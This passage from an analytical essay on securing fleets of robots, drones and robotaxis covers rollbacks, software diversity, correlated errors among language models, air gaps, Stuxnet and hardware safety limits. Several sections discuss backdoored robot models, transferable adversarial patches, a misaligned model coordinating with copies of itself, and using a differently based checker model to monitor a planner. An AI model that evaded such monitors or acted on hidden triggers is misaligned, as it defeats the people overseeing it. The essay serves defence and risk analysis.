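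An update that changes the rollback mechanism itself is especially dangerous. If a new bootloader can't start either partition, the old version is still in memory but nothing can run it. A robot developer in hadiaali's thread leaves the small bootloader that switches between versions unchanged during normal updates, but this also leaves any security hole in it unpatched. When an operator must replace the bootloader, it makes sense to do so separately from other changes, in small batches, at a depot where somebody can repair the machines by cable.

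Malicious software can also sabotage a rollback. If it has enough control over the machine, it can overwrite the old version or falsely report that the rollback succeeded. A separate chip can help by restarting the old version unless the new one regularly reports that it is healthy, but malware can send those reports too. The operator then needs a way to force a return to the old version from outside the running software, and a copy of that version that the running software can't change.

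Even a working rollback mechanism can fail to remove a fault that is discovered late. Two partitions hold only the current version and the one before it. If an operator releases weekly and takes five weeks to discover a fault, both partitions contain it, so the operator has to send an older version over the network. That version may be unable to read maps or settings that newer versions have converted, or to communicate with servers that have since changed. It may also bring back a security hole that attackers now know about.

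CISA, the FBI and ACSC advise planning especially carefully for cases where automatic rollback is impossible. They say designers commonly let an operator switch off part of a configuration and leave the rest running. Waymo did something similar when it kept its cars off freeways while engineers worked on a fix.

Operators can test rollback in advance, and CrowdStrike (2024) included it in the improved testing it promised after the crash. The detection formula applies here too, with rollback attempts in place of machine-hours. If 300 rollbacks in a row succeed, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% would fail. In a fleet of 10,000, a 1% failure rate could still leave up to 100 machines that somebody has to visit. Rolling back the whole fleet is also a fleet-wide change, so it too should start with a small group unless the machines are in immediate danger.

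## Diversity of software, models and suppliers

A staged rollout protects a fleet only if somebody notices the problem during the trial. Software diversity, the use of different implementations, models or suppliers in different parts of a fleet, can limit the damage even from a flaw that nobody has noticed. If a quarter of an army's drones run one autopilot and the rest run something else, malware written for that autopilot should leave three quarters of them flying, though this depends on how different the programs are.

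### The monoculture debate

In *CyberInsecurity*, seven security experts warned that Microsoft Windows had become a monoculture, like a crop of a single potato variety that one disease can wipe out (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They argued that a spare computer protects against a random breakdown, but not against an attack that can reach every computer with the same security hole. Worms (programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next) such as Nimda and Slammer had spread quickly because the next computer was likely to run the same software. The experts concluded that the only protection was to use more than one kind of computer. The paper was published by an industry association that had long warned about Microsoft's dominance, but the argument about worms applies to any dominant product.

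The warning had little effect. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, businesses were betting that diversifying would cost more than it returned. Bradner (2004) agreed that an organisation with ten unrelated operating systems would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from any one flaw, though it might be an important 10%. But he thought it would be nearly impossible to find more than three unrelated systems.

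Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, later found flaws in its argument. In *Software Monoculture*, published on Schneier on Security, he writes that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert staff. He also thinks two systems are little better than one, because diversity in nature comes from hundreds of varieties.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, say that the conventional view of monocultures oversimplifies and misleads. Their article followed a workshop for the US Air Force, which was about to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop's report, published in Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), divides attacks into three classes:

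- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how somebody set up a machine. Uniformity helps here, because experts can perfect a single configuration.
- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself. Uniformity makes these worse.
- Trust attacks start from one captured machine and move to others that trust it. Diversity makes these worse, because the attacker can pick whichever machine is easiest to capture.

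The attack on Viasat's modems began with a misconfigured remote-access device. Using a second brand of modem wouldn't have corrected that mistake, and a second management network would have added another system that could be misconfigured. The secret built into all of Unitree's robots is a better example of the risk Geer and colleagues feared, that one flaw can expose every machine running the same software.

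Birman and Schneider recommend combining a monoculture with automated diversity. Each computer runs the same program but arranges it differently in memory, so an attack that relies on one arrangement usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it. This takes little effort, and an attacker who could otherwise have redirected a fleet's machines can often only stop them. But Schneider's report cautions that availability is crucial in combat, and a drone may fall if its autopilot crashes. Automated diversity also doesn't protect against a misaligned model or a fault in the driving logic, since every copy still makes the same decisions.

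Running the same software on many machines can even help defend them. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that identical copies of a program watch for attacks and warn one another. A warning from one machine is most useful to others with the same weakness.

### Four stacks and a common component

Suppose an operator divides a fleet equally among four software stacks, meaning complete sets of software from the operating system up. Each has a 2% chance per year that an attacker compromises it. If the four are independent, the probability that the attacker compromises exactly k of them is

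P(k) = C(4, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁴⁻ᵏ

where C(4, k) is the number of ways to choose k stacks out of four. The last column of the table adds a component that all four share, such as a signing service, with a 0.5% yearly chance of a compromise that exposes the whole fleet.

| Yearly result | One stack | Four independent stacks | Four stacks with a common component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets some part of the fleet | 2% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
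| Attacker gets at least half | 2% | 0.23% | 0.73% |
| Attacker gets all of it | 2% | 0.000016% | 0.5% |
| Average share compromised | 2% | 2% | 2.5% |

The common component makes total loss about 30,000 times more likely than it would be with four independent stacks. Diversity still reduces the chance of total loss from 2.5%, for a uniform fleet with the same component, to 0.5%. Without the common component, diversity would reduce it by a factor of 125,000.

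Diversity replaces rare total losses with more frequent partial ones, without reducing the average loss. This is worthwhile if losing the whole fleet does more than four times as much harm as losing a quarter of it. That seems likely for an army that would otherwise have no drones left, or for a city whose recovery crews can clear only 50 cars a day.

By this arithmetic, Schneier is too pessimistic about having only two systems. Two independent stacks reduce the chance of total loss from 2% to 0.04%, so adding more can reduce it by at most another 0.04 percentage points. His point about expertise is stronger. If an operator spreads the same security staff over four stacks and each becomes twice as easy to compromise, the average loss doubles to 4%, and an attacker gets into some part of the fleet in 15% of years. The chance of losing at least half the fleet is 0.9%, still less than half the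 uniform fleet's 2%.

An operator can't confirm the figure of 0.000016% by experience, because such a fleet would run for about six million years, on average, before a total loss. Butler and Finelli make the same objection to redundant software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. No feasible experiment can show that separately written programs fail independently when failures have to be extremely rare. Researchers can test less reliable programs, and have found that those don't fail independently.

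### Separate programmers, same mistakes

In the best-known test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random cases.

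Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and programs from both universities shared some of them. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true with the limited precision of a computer.

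Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen without any contact between programmers. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x, and let p be its average over the inputs that occur in use. For two programs picked at random,

P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = p² + Var(θ)

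Unless every input is equally hard, programs written by different people fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard inputs.

Suppose programs fail on 0.1% of inputs on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two independently written programs both fail in one case in a million. If instead one program in ten fails on each of the hardest 1% of inputs and none fail on the rest, the average is the same, but both programs fail in one case in 10,000. A majority vote of three programs would then fail in about 0.028% of cases, compared with 0.1% for a single program. That is still almost a hundred times the failure rate that voting would give if all inputs were equally hard. On inputs that more than half of programmers get wrong, voting makes failure more likely.

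Coned-off lanes and police hand signals probably trouble several companies' robotaxi software, so a city that divides its streets between two operators may gain less protection than it would if their failures were independent.

AI coding tools have made the experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 23 AI models and had each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million cases that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many had made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language helped little. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81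 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues still recommend the method, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that vote. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been 173. Voting hardly helped with the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. About two thirds of the groups never failed. No accepted program from OpenAI's Codex failed either, so a buyer who chose Codex would have gained nothing from voting.

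### AI models that share their errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different language models make the same mistake. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. A fleet operator who picks the best model from each of two suppliers may therefore get less diversity than one who picks worse models.

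Several studies from 2026 express this overlap as a number of independent opinions. For k models with an average correlation φ between the errors of each pair, the formula is

Effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between the models was 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models of the same kind could never raise that above 2.6. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters in a forecasting task. Models from different suppliers seem to be only slightly better than copies of one model.

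Mixing strong and weak models may reduce shared errors more than mixing leading ones from different companies. On one test in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as among Google's own models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download. However, part of the fleet would then run a less accurate model.

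Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together, as they do for machines. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), whereas the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how to read such results. When they allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But they show that this correction can hide a real monoculture, because if all the models in a sample have the same weakness, the questions that expose it look hard.

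Models may fail together because they were trained similarly or because the situation is hard. The same number of machines fail either way, but the remedy differs. If the situation is hard for every model, a second supplier won't help much, and it would be better to keep machines out of it or collect more data about it. If the cause is similar training, a supplier with different data might help. All of these experiments used text, so the overlap in failures between two driving models could be larger or smaller.

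### What different robots have in common

PX4 and ArduPilot are the two main open-source autopilots for drones. An army that flies both can still have shared points of failure, because both can run on the Pixhawk family of circuit boards and both exchange messages in the MAVLink format. Operators can also command both with QGroundControl, so a malicious release of that program could reach both kinds of drone.

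Ground robots have similar overlaps. Many use ROS 2, open-source software that lets a robot's sensors, planner and motors exchange data. Developers can choose among several messaging programs for it, but most implement the same standard, DDS. In 2021, security researchers disclosed vulnerabilities in six DDS implementations. Schneider's report had warned that a successful standard is itself a monoculture, and that running different implementations can't protect against a flaw in the standard.

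Robots and drones from many makers use Nvidia's Jetson computers. In 2018, researchers published a flaw in the startup code of Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip, which powered both an early Jetson and the Nintendo Switch games console. Nvidia couldn't correct the chips already sold, because that code is in read-only memory. An attacker needed physical access to each device, which limited the danger.

Suppliers may also start from the same AI model. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes how an attacker can use a public robot model to design an image patch that makes a robot move wrongly. The patch also works against models fine-tuned from the public one, even for tasks the attacker knows nothing about. Krishnan and Ting (2026), in *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, propose using a small language model from the Llama, Phi or Gemma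 families on the operator's phone to turn spoken instructions into drone commands. If other developers choose from the same short list, drones with unrelated autopilots could misinterpret an order in the same way.

Companies that otherwise share nothing can depend on the same cloud provider. A failure in one of Amazon's cloud regions in October 2025 disrupted Snapchat, Signal and Ring doorbells. Two robot makers that rent servers in the same region could lose access to their planning models at the same time. Companies also share hardware suppliers, as with the Chinese drone parts that Steckler mentions.

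An operator can look for some shared components by asking suppliers to list what they use. If a supplier won't say, comparing how products behave can reveal what they share. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. A buyer could run two robot models on the same difficult scenes and compare their mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends using models' behaviour to estimate how they are related, then checking the estimate against actual failures.

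Finding a component that the stacks share is usually more useful than buying another stack. In the four-stack fleet, adding a fifth independent stack would leave the chance of total loss at almost exactly 0.5%, while halving the risk in the shared component would cut it to about 0.25%.

### Airliners and Ethereum

Aircraft makers build diversity into each aircraft. On the Airbus A310, two different programs on two different processors control the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed. According to Knight and Leveson, the system constantly compares the programs' outputs and disconnects if they differ too much for too long. The crew can then land safely by other means. In the same period, Swedish railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed.

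The later A320 has two elevator aileron computers and three spoiler elevator computers. The two types use different processors and separately written software. Each of the Boeing 777's main flight computers contains three types of processor, but all of them run the same program, translated by different compilers. This protects against a faulty chip or compiler, but not against a mistake in the program. The Airbus approach has limits too, since the A320's second type of computer didn't keep the JetBlue aircraft from pitching down in 2025.

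A robotaxi could carry two planners and stop whenever they disagree. If each planner independently makes a mistake in one decision out of 1,000, the car will stop about twice in 1,000 decisions, but it will rarely act on a mistake that only one planner made. Aircraft and railway signals have a well-tested response to disagreement, whereas a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new danger.

Ethereum, a public ledger best known for its digital currency, relies on diversity between machines. Its validators, the computers that check and approve new entries, can run any of several client programs written by separate teams. An entry becomes final only when validators holding at least two thirds of the money pledged to the network approve it. A bug that takes a client offline therefore can't stop the ledger if the validators running that client hold less than a third of the money. Worse, a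 bug in a client whose validators hold more than two thirds could make a false entry final.

In December 2025, shortly after an upgrade to the network, a bug overloaded computers running the client Prysm. Participation fell to about 75%, still above the two thirds needed to make entries final, so entries continued to become final while operators applied a workaround. If all validators had used Prysm, the ledger would have stopped. Diversity helped less in May 2023, when an unusual burst of messages overloaded both Prysm and another client, Teku, and the network twice stopped making entries final, for up to about an hour.

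A few faulty Ethereum validators can't finalize anything without the agreement of others. Robots lack this protection, because a hijacked car can hit someone without any other car's approval.

### What a second stack costs

AI coding tools have greatly reduced the cost of writing another version of a program, but the programs in these experiments were small. The students' versions had 327 to 1,004 lines of code, while a self-driving prototype may have 250 million or more. Each additional software stack also needs its own tests, security patches and specialists.

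Testing becomes slower because each stack runs on fewer machines. Finding a fault that occurs once in 100,000 machine-hours takes about 300,000 machine-hours of operation. A uniform fleet of 10,000 machines accumulates those in 30 hours if all of them have the update. With four stacks of 2,500 machines, each stack needs five days, even if the operator updates all its machines at once instead of in stages. A lesson from one stack may also not apply to the others. When Waymo's cars misjudged chains and gates, one correction fixed the whole fleet, but with four stacks engineers would have had to check and possibly correct each one.

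Using different systems also means that people have more to learn. The workshop report mentions that staff need less retraining when they move to another part of an organisation if its systems are uniform. A soldier trained on one ground control program can take over from a wounded colleague in another unit only if that unit uses the same program. Equipment may also be incompatible, as when one maker's batteries don't fit another's drones. Connecting different systems requires translation software, which can become a new component that they all share.

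An operator can avoid some of these costs by diversifying only the parts most likely to cause a total loss. Using two signing services, two cloud hosts or two base models is expensive, but much less so than maintaining four complete stacks. An army could also keep a small reserve of drones from a different supplier, mainly for when it has to ground the rest. If the Bundeswehr had such a reserve, an attack like the one on Quantum Systems would do it less harm.

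### How much of a fleet an attacker needs

In Wuhan, about a tenth of Baidu's cars stopped and caused serious trouble, so stopping a quarter of a fleet would be enough to block a city. Dividing the fleet into four stacks therefore raises an attacker's chance of blocking the city from 2% to 7.8% a year, although the jam would be smaller, with perhaps 250 stopped cars instead of 1,000. Dividing the fleet also makes it more likely that an attacker could spy on an army's flight plans or drive cars into a crowd, since the attacker can choose the weakest stack.

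An attacker who wants to disarm an army or take over a country has to compromise most of the machines, or at least more than the defenders can overcome. Four independent stacks reduce the chance of this from 2% to 0.23% or less, so diversity is a much better defence against a takeover than against terrorism.

The way stacks are distributed among cities also affects how much damage one compromise can do. If every city has an even mixture of four stacks, one compromise can block traffic in all of them, because a quarter of the cars is enough. If each city uses only one stack, a compromise blocks only the cities that use the affected stack. Armies, however, usually need to mix stacks within each unit, because a unit whose drones all run one stack could lose them all in an attack, while a mixed unit would keep some.

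The unaffected machines can replace the others more easily than they can restrain them. A healthy robotaxi can carry passengers and report where hijacked cars are, but it can stop one only by blocking its way or ramming it. Armed drones could in principle shoot hijacked ones down. Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat between forces that aim at each other, suggests that numbers would count for a lot. If 750 healthy drones fight 250 hijacked ones of equal quality, the survivors number about

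√(750² − 250²) ≈ 707

If the attacker controls two stacks instead of one, the sides are equal at 500 each. Surprise could also make the sides equal, because if the hijacked drones destroy 500 healthy ones on the ground, only 250 remain to fight them. The healthy drones would also need a reliable way to tell which drones had been hijacked. An attacker might fake a hijacking to trick the defenders into ordering an attack on their own healthy drones.

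Operators may do better to intervene before the machines act, by having one AI model check another's plans and hold back any that look wrong. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of plans. A checker that misses a tenth of these mistakes lets through one dangerous plan in 1,000, but a checker that would make half of the same mistakes itself lets through at least five. When Kim and colleagues used language models to grade others, the graders marked wrong answers as correct if they had made the same mistake, and they especially overrated weaker models from their own company.

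The checker's origin matters even more when the risk is misalignment. In the experiment where a model's preference for owls spread to another model through lists of numbers, the trait hardly passed between models that had started from different weights. A checker built on a different base model is therefore less likely to have inherited the planner's aims, and may be the better choice even if it is somewhat less accurate than a second copy of the planner.

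## Air gaps and limits an update cannot change

An operator who stages updates or runs several software stacks still lets every machine take in new software over a network. Operators can also cut that connection, or use machines built with limits that no update can remove. The strictest separation is an air gap, where a system has no outside network connection and people have to carry data in by hand. Most military equipment is already offline, as Steckler points out, but robotaxis that get maps and remote help by radio couldn't work that way, so their operators would need a weaker form of separation.

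### Degrees of separation

In January 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from six other countries published advice on connecting industrial equipment. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* describes several arrangements between a permanent connection and none. One uses a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. The simplest kind is an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If the diode points outward, a factory can send out sensor readings, but nothing can come back through it, even if somebody misconfigures the network. Another arrangement opens a connection only when somebody needs it.

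| Separation | What it blocks | What can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| No network at all | Remote commands and downloads | Anything on a USB stick, a technician's laptop or a replacement part |
| One-way link outward | The same, but the operator can still monitor the machines | The same things, carried in by hand |
| One-way link inward | Theft of data, and replies to an attacker | Any file or command the sender puts on the link |
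| Updates only by cable at an authorised station | Software downloads by radio | A bad update from the server behind the station, and commands over any radio link the machine keeps |
| Network closed during operation | Remote commands and updates while the machine works | Anything that arrives while the network is open and stays on the machine |

The NCSC warns that infected laptops and vulnerable updates can give attackers a way into an air-gapped network. It also notes that operators may not know where their network ends, because their diagrams may omit an unsecured radio link inside the plant. Unitree robots in a warehouse disconnected from the internet could still infect each other over Bluetooth.

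Attackers can send commands across an air gap. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a spying campaign linked to North Korea that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. The attackers used removable drives to infect isolated systems and to pass commands and information between them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks*. Because people have to carry the drives, such commands arrive far too slowly to steer a car, but they can still set the date on which a machine acts.

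### Stuxnet

The best-known code to cross an air gap is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) concluded from the code that the attackers got in through contractors, whose security was weaker than the plant's. The contractors brought infected laptops and USB sticks past the guards and connected them to the plant's most important systems. They also spread the malware to their other customers, and it eventually infected roughly 100,000 computers around the world.

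Stuxnet contained two separate attacks. The older one took over the system that protected the centrifuges from excess gas pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the control room while it closed valves to raise the pressure. The newer attack ran about once a month and changed the centrifuges' speed. It raised the speed from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. The next time it ran, it slowed the centrifuges almost to a stop and then sped them up again, which took them through speeds at which they vibrate and can break.

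Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual breakage would explain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond thought Stuxnet could have been the cause (*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, 2010). Langner cautions that no outsider knows how many controllers it infected. He estimates that it delayed Iran's programme by about two years. The damage was limited partly because Iran kept thousands of spare centrifuges, and partly because the attackers seem to have preferred to wear the machines out slowly, since wrecking them suddenly would have exposed the attack.

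Cutting the network can take away an attacker's control without ending the attack. In August 2010, Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the servers that Stuxnet's attackers had used to monitor and modify the campaign. The code already on the controllers could keep running by itself, as its designers had intended, and the attackers had no way to call it off.

### Updates at a wired station

Vermeer and colleagues suggest a weaker form of separation for robots. A robot would accept new software only while at rest and wired to an authorised charging station. They expect three benefits:

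- Robots would get regular updates, and urgent ones when attackers find a new security hole.
- No update would run while a robot was working, so a glitch during installation couldn't make it drop something or fall on somebody.
- Attackers would find it harder to hijack a robot or insert malware during an update.

These are real advantages, especially over robots that accept software from anyone in radio range. But if all stations get their updates from one central server, a bad update on that server still reaches every robot, only more slowly. A fault may also appear long after a safe installation, as it did in the Jeeps that lost power on the highway.

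The delay depends on how often the robots charge. If each robot in a fleet of 10,000 plugs in once a day, at times spread evenly over the day, the share that has the bad update after t hours is t/24. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, by which time it would have reached about 5% of this fleet, or 540 robots. The stations therefore unintentionally stage the rollout, which limits the damage from an obvious fault but gives no protection against one that takes a week to notice, because every robot would have the update within a day.

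The Russian "1001" firmware for DJI drones had the same weakness. Shakirov, in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, explains that soldiers couldn't download it and had to take their drones to a service centre, where staff installed it from a special laptop. The developers apparently wanted to keep the firmware away from civilians and Ukrainians. But the laptops at these centres, of which there were more than 400 by August 2024, took updates from a remote server, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. When attackers broke into the developers' servers in July 2025, the developers had to tell all the centres to stop.

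The developers say the centres had been converting about 560 drones a day that spring, a figure outsiders can't verify. If the attackers had quietly replaced the firmware instead of displaying false messages, about 3,900 drones would have received the altered version within a week at that rate, all through a technician's laptop.

An operator can reduce this risk by making the stations less dependent on one server. Stations in different cities could hold an update for different numbers of days before offering it, and each could check the file's hash against one received by another route.

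Vermeer and colleagues propose a partial air gap. They would ban wireless reception from unauthorised sources, but would require a secure radio link for human controllers, as well as receivers for signals that keep robots away from dangerous places or shut them down safely. People need a way to stop a malfunctioning robot, but a forged shutdown signal could stop a whole fleet, and a stolen control key might redirect it. The danger is smaller if the emergency receiver accepts only a few fixed commands, such as "stop", and can't load software.

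### A flaw that is already inside

An air gap isolates a machine from outside networks, so it does not protect against a flaw in a model already on the machine. The backdoored robot models that failed when a mug came into view needed only a camera to trigger the failure. Stuxnet's older attack likewise started when a particular combination of conditions occurred in the plant, with no signal from outside.

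A fleet-wide attack doesn't need a network if every machine has a clock. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about ten minutes in a year, so ten thousand isolated robots could all act within the same half hour on a date somebody wrote into their software a year earlier.

An air gap can block a trigger that must arrive over the network, such as a phrase in an instruction sent to every robot. It also prevents a misaligned model from consulting a larger model in the cloud or exchanging messages with distant copies of itself. Blocking this communication matters most for a model that makes plans, and much less for one that has learned to do a single harmful thing when it sees a certain object.

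But cameras, microphones and satellite receivers are inputs too. A drone with no data link may still receive satellite positioning signals, and an attacker could use a particular location, real or faked, as the trigger. If engineers closed all these inputs, the machine couldn't do its job.

### Late patches and lost recalls

The most obvious drawback of separation is that repairs arrive late. If each technician updated thirty robots a day by cable, the rate in hadiaali's fleet, 20 technicians would need about 17 working days to update 10,000 robots. When an operator chooses not to update a device and leaves it with a known vulnerability, the NCSC calls this "self-established obsolescence".

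Whether separation is still worthwhile depends on how much it reduces attacks. Let a be the daily chance that an attacker takes over a machine with a known hole, and D the average number of days until the machine gets the fix. For small values:

Chance of a takeover before the fix ≈ aD

If a connected machine gets a security fix after one day and an isolated one gets it after 30, isolation helps against that vulnerability only if it makes attacks more than 30 times rarer. It probably does for a computer that anyone on the internet could otherwise reach. It may not for a robot that technicians connect every week to a laptop they also use at other factories.

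Isolating a fleet also prevents the operator from intervening. If Waymo's cars had been isolated, the company couldn't have told them to pull over during the San Francisco blackout or tightened their weather limits overnight. With an outward data diode, it could have seen the cars getting stuck but couldn't have sent them instructions.

The NCSC recommends designing important systems so that they can run without outside connections, then cutting those connections when there is a threat. The operator can disconnect a single compromised supplier or, if the whole site is in danger, close everything except an outbound data diode, which only lets data out. The operator should practise this and check that its contracts allow technicians to visit when remote support is unavailable. For most civilian fleets this seems better than a permanent air gap, because they can still get fixes quickly in normal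 times. However, it depends on someone detecting the attack, which took months in the SolarWinds case.

### Changing drones at the front

Drones seem poorly suited to slow updates, because both sides in Ukraine constantly adapt to jamming. Radio frequencies on the battlefield can change within a day, according to Euromaidan Press (2025), so a drone that had to return to a depot for each change would be of little use.

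But changing a frequency doesn't always require new software. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian radio and flight firmware that lets crews change frequencies by hand and can also switch channels automatically. If developers supply a range of safe settings in advance, they can send new firmware less often and by a more careful route.

The "1001" firmware suggests that hand installation can keep up with fairly frequent releases. Service centres, some of them close to the front, installed the firmware by hand. It had reached version 53 about two years after the first release, so if the numbers are consecutive, the developers released a new version roughly every two weeks. A drone that survives only a few flights may never need a second update.

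Fibre-optic drones further reduce the need for radio changes because they have no radio control signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that they now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Outsiders can't send commands to these drones by radio either, though malware on the pilot's computer could still control them.

Opposing forces also study what an update could change. In Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025), an electronic warfare officer in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade describes how his unit examines the chip of a Russian drone it couldn't jam. If the chip supports 300 to 1,100 MHz and the Russians are using 700 or 900, they can move anywhere in that range with a firmware update, so the brigade orders jammers for the range's other frequencies in advance. The brigade can plan this way because an update can't make the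 radio work at frequencies its hardware doesn't support.

### Limits built into the machine

The same principle can protect people from a fleet. A hostile update can't remove a limit that is in the hardware, no matter who signed it. Limits in software are much weaker. DJI's drones came with restrictions on height, distance and where they could fly, and the "1001" firmware removed them from 250,000 drones by May 2025, according to its developers.

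Hardware caps on speed and force are the simplest limits that an update cannot change. A designer can choose a motor too weak to crush a hand, gears that keep an arm slow, or a metal stop that prevents a joint from turning too far. Vermeer and colleagues suggest making gardening and housekeeping robots slower and giving robots that lift elderly people a weaker grip. They also suggest giving a robot only as much computing power as its task needs, so that it can't run a large general model even if somebody installs one.

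Caps work best on machines that don't need much power. A 50 kg delivery robot at walking pace, 6 km/h, has a kinetic energy of about 70 joules, while a two-tonne car at 50 km/h has about 190,000. No cap could make the car as harmless as the delivery robot and still leave it useful in traffic. A humanoid that has to lift heavy boxes has the same problem.

Besides checking signatures, read-only startup code can contain a small rescue program that runs when somebody holds down a button. Hostile software can't erase that program, so a technician can use it to recover control of the machine, unless the read-only code has a flaw like the one in Nvidia's Tegra chip.

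For weapons, a person can be the limit. If a soldier has to insert a plug or remove a pin before the explosive can go off, no update can arm a drone in storage. Suppose an army launches 9,000 drones a day, as Ukraine does, and each is armed for half an hour. The average number armed at any moment is then

9,000 × 0.5/24 ≈ 190

A hostile update that acted at a fixed time could turn about 190 armed drones on their own side, rather than the thousands in stock. An update could instead redirect each drone after launch, but crews would probably stop launching once the first few had turned around. The pin protects the base and the people in it, but not anyone near a drone that is already armed and in the air.

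### A hostile arm with an intact safety controller

Factory robots have the best-developed protection of this kind. Many have a safety controller, a computer separate from the one that plans the robot's work. It monitors the robot's speed and position and cuts power to the motors if either exceeds a limit. It usually has two channels that check each other, and if they disagree, it also stops the robot.

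The 2011 version of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, required only a few safety functions. The 2025 revision requires more than 20, and every manufacturer has gaps to close, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The revision also introduces cybersecurity requirements where they affect safety, as the American standards body ANSI notes. But the scope in ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes military and airborne robots, service robots and consumer products, so it leaves out most of the machines the public could encounter.

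Suppose an attacker has replaced the main software of a factory arm, but its safety controller and laser scanner are intact. The arm is allowed to move at up to 2 metres per second when nobody is near, and at up to 0.25 metres per second when the scanner detects a person within 2 metres. A worker walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The attacker's software ignores the slower limit and swings the arm towards the worker at full speed.

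The safety controller needs 0.1 seconds to detect this and cut the power, and the brakes then slow the arm by 5 metres per second every second. So the arm travels

2 × 0.1 + 2²/(2 × 5) = 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 metres

The arm stops after 0.5 seconds, during which the worker walks 0.8 metres. Their combined movement closes 1.4 of the 2 metres between them, so the arm stops 0.6 metres short of the worker. What the main software is meant to do doesn't affect this calculation, because the designer already had to assume the worst movement the motors can produce.

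The attacker can still do anything the limits allow. At 0.25 metres per second the arm may touch the worker, but with a 64th of the energy it has at full speed. Contact would probably be harmless with a blunt gripper, but not with a blade. The arm can also drop parts, make weak welds or repeatedly trigger its own safety stop. If the same update reached a thousand arms, the safety controllers might prevent a thousand injuries but not a halt in production or thousands of defective cars.

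Stuxnet's two attacks show how much depends on the protection system. The speed attack left that system intact, so it could still isolate broken centrifuges and keep the rest running. But the system didn't limit the centrifuges' speed, so they could still break. The pressure attack took over the protection system, which ran on a programmable industrial controller. Langner observes that safety systems often use the same hardware as ordinary control systems, and that their designers added redundancy in case of breakdowns but didn't intend the systems to withstand an attacker.

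### When the safety controller shares the update channel

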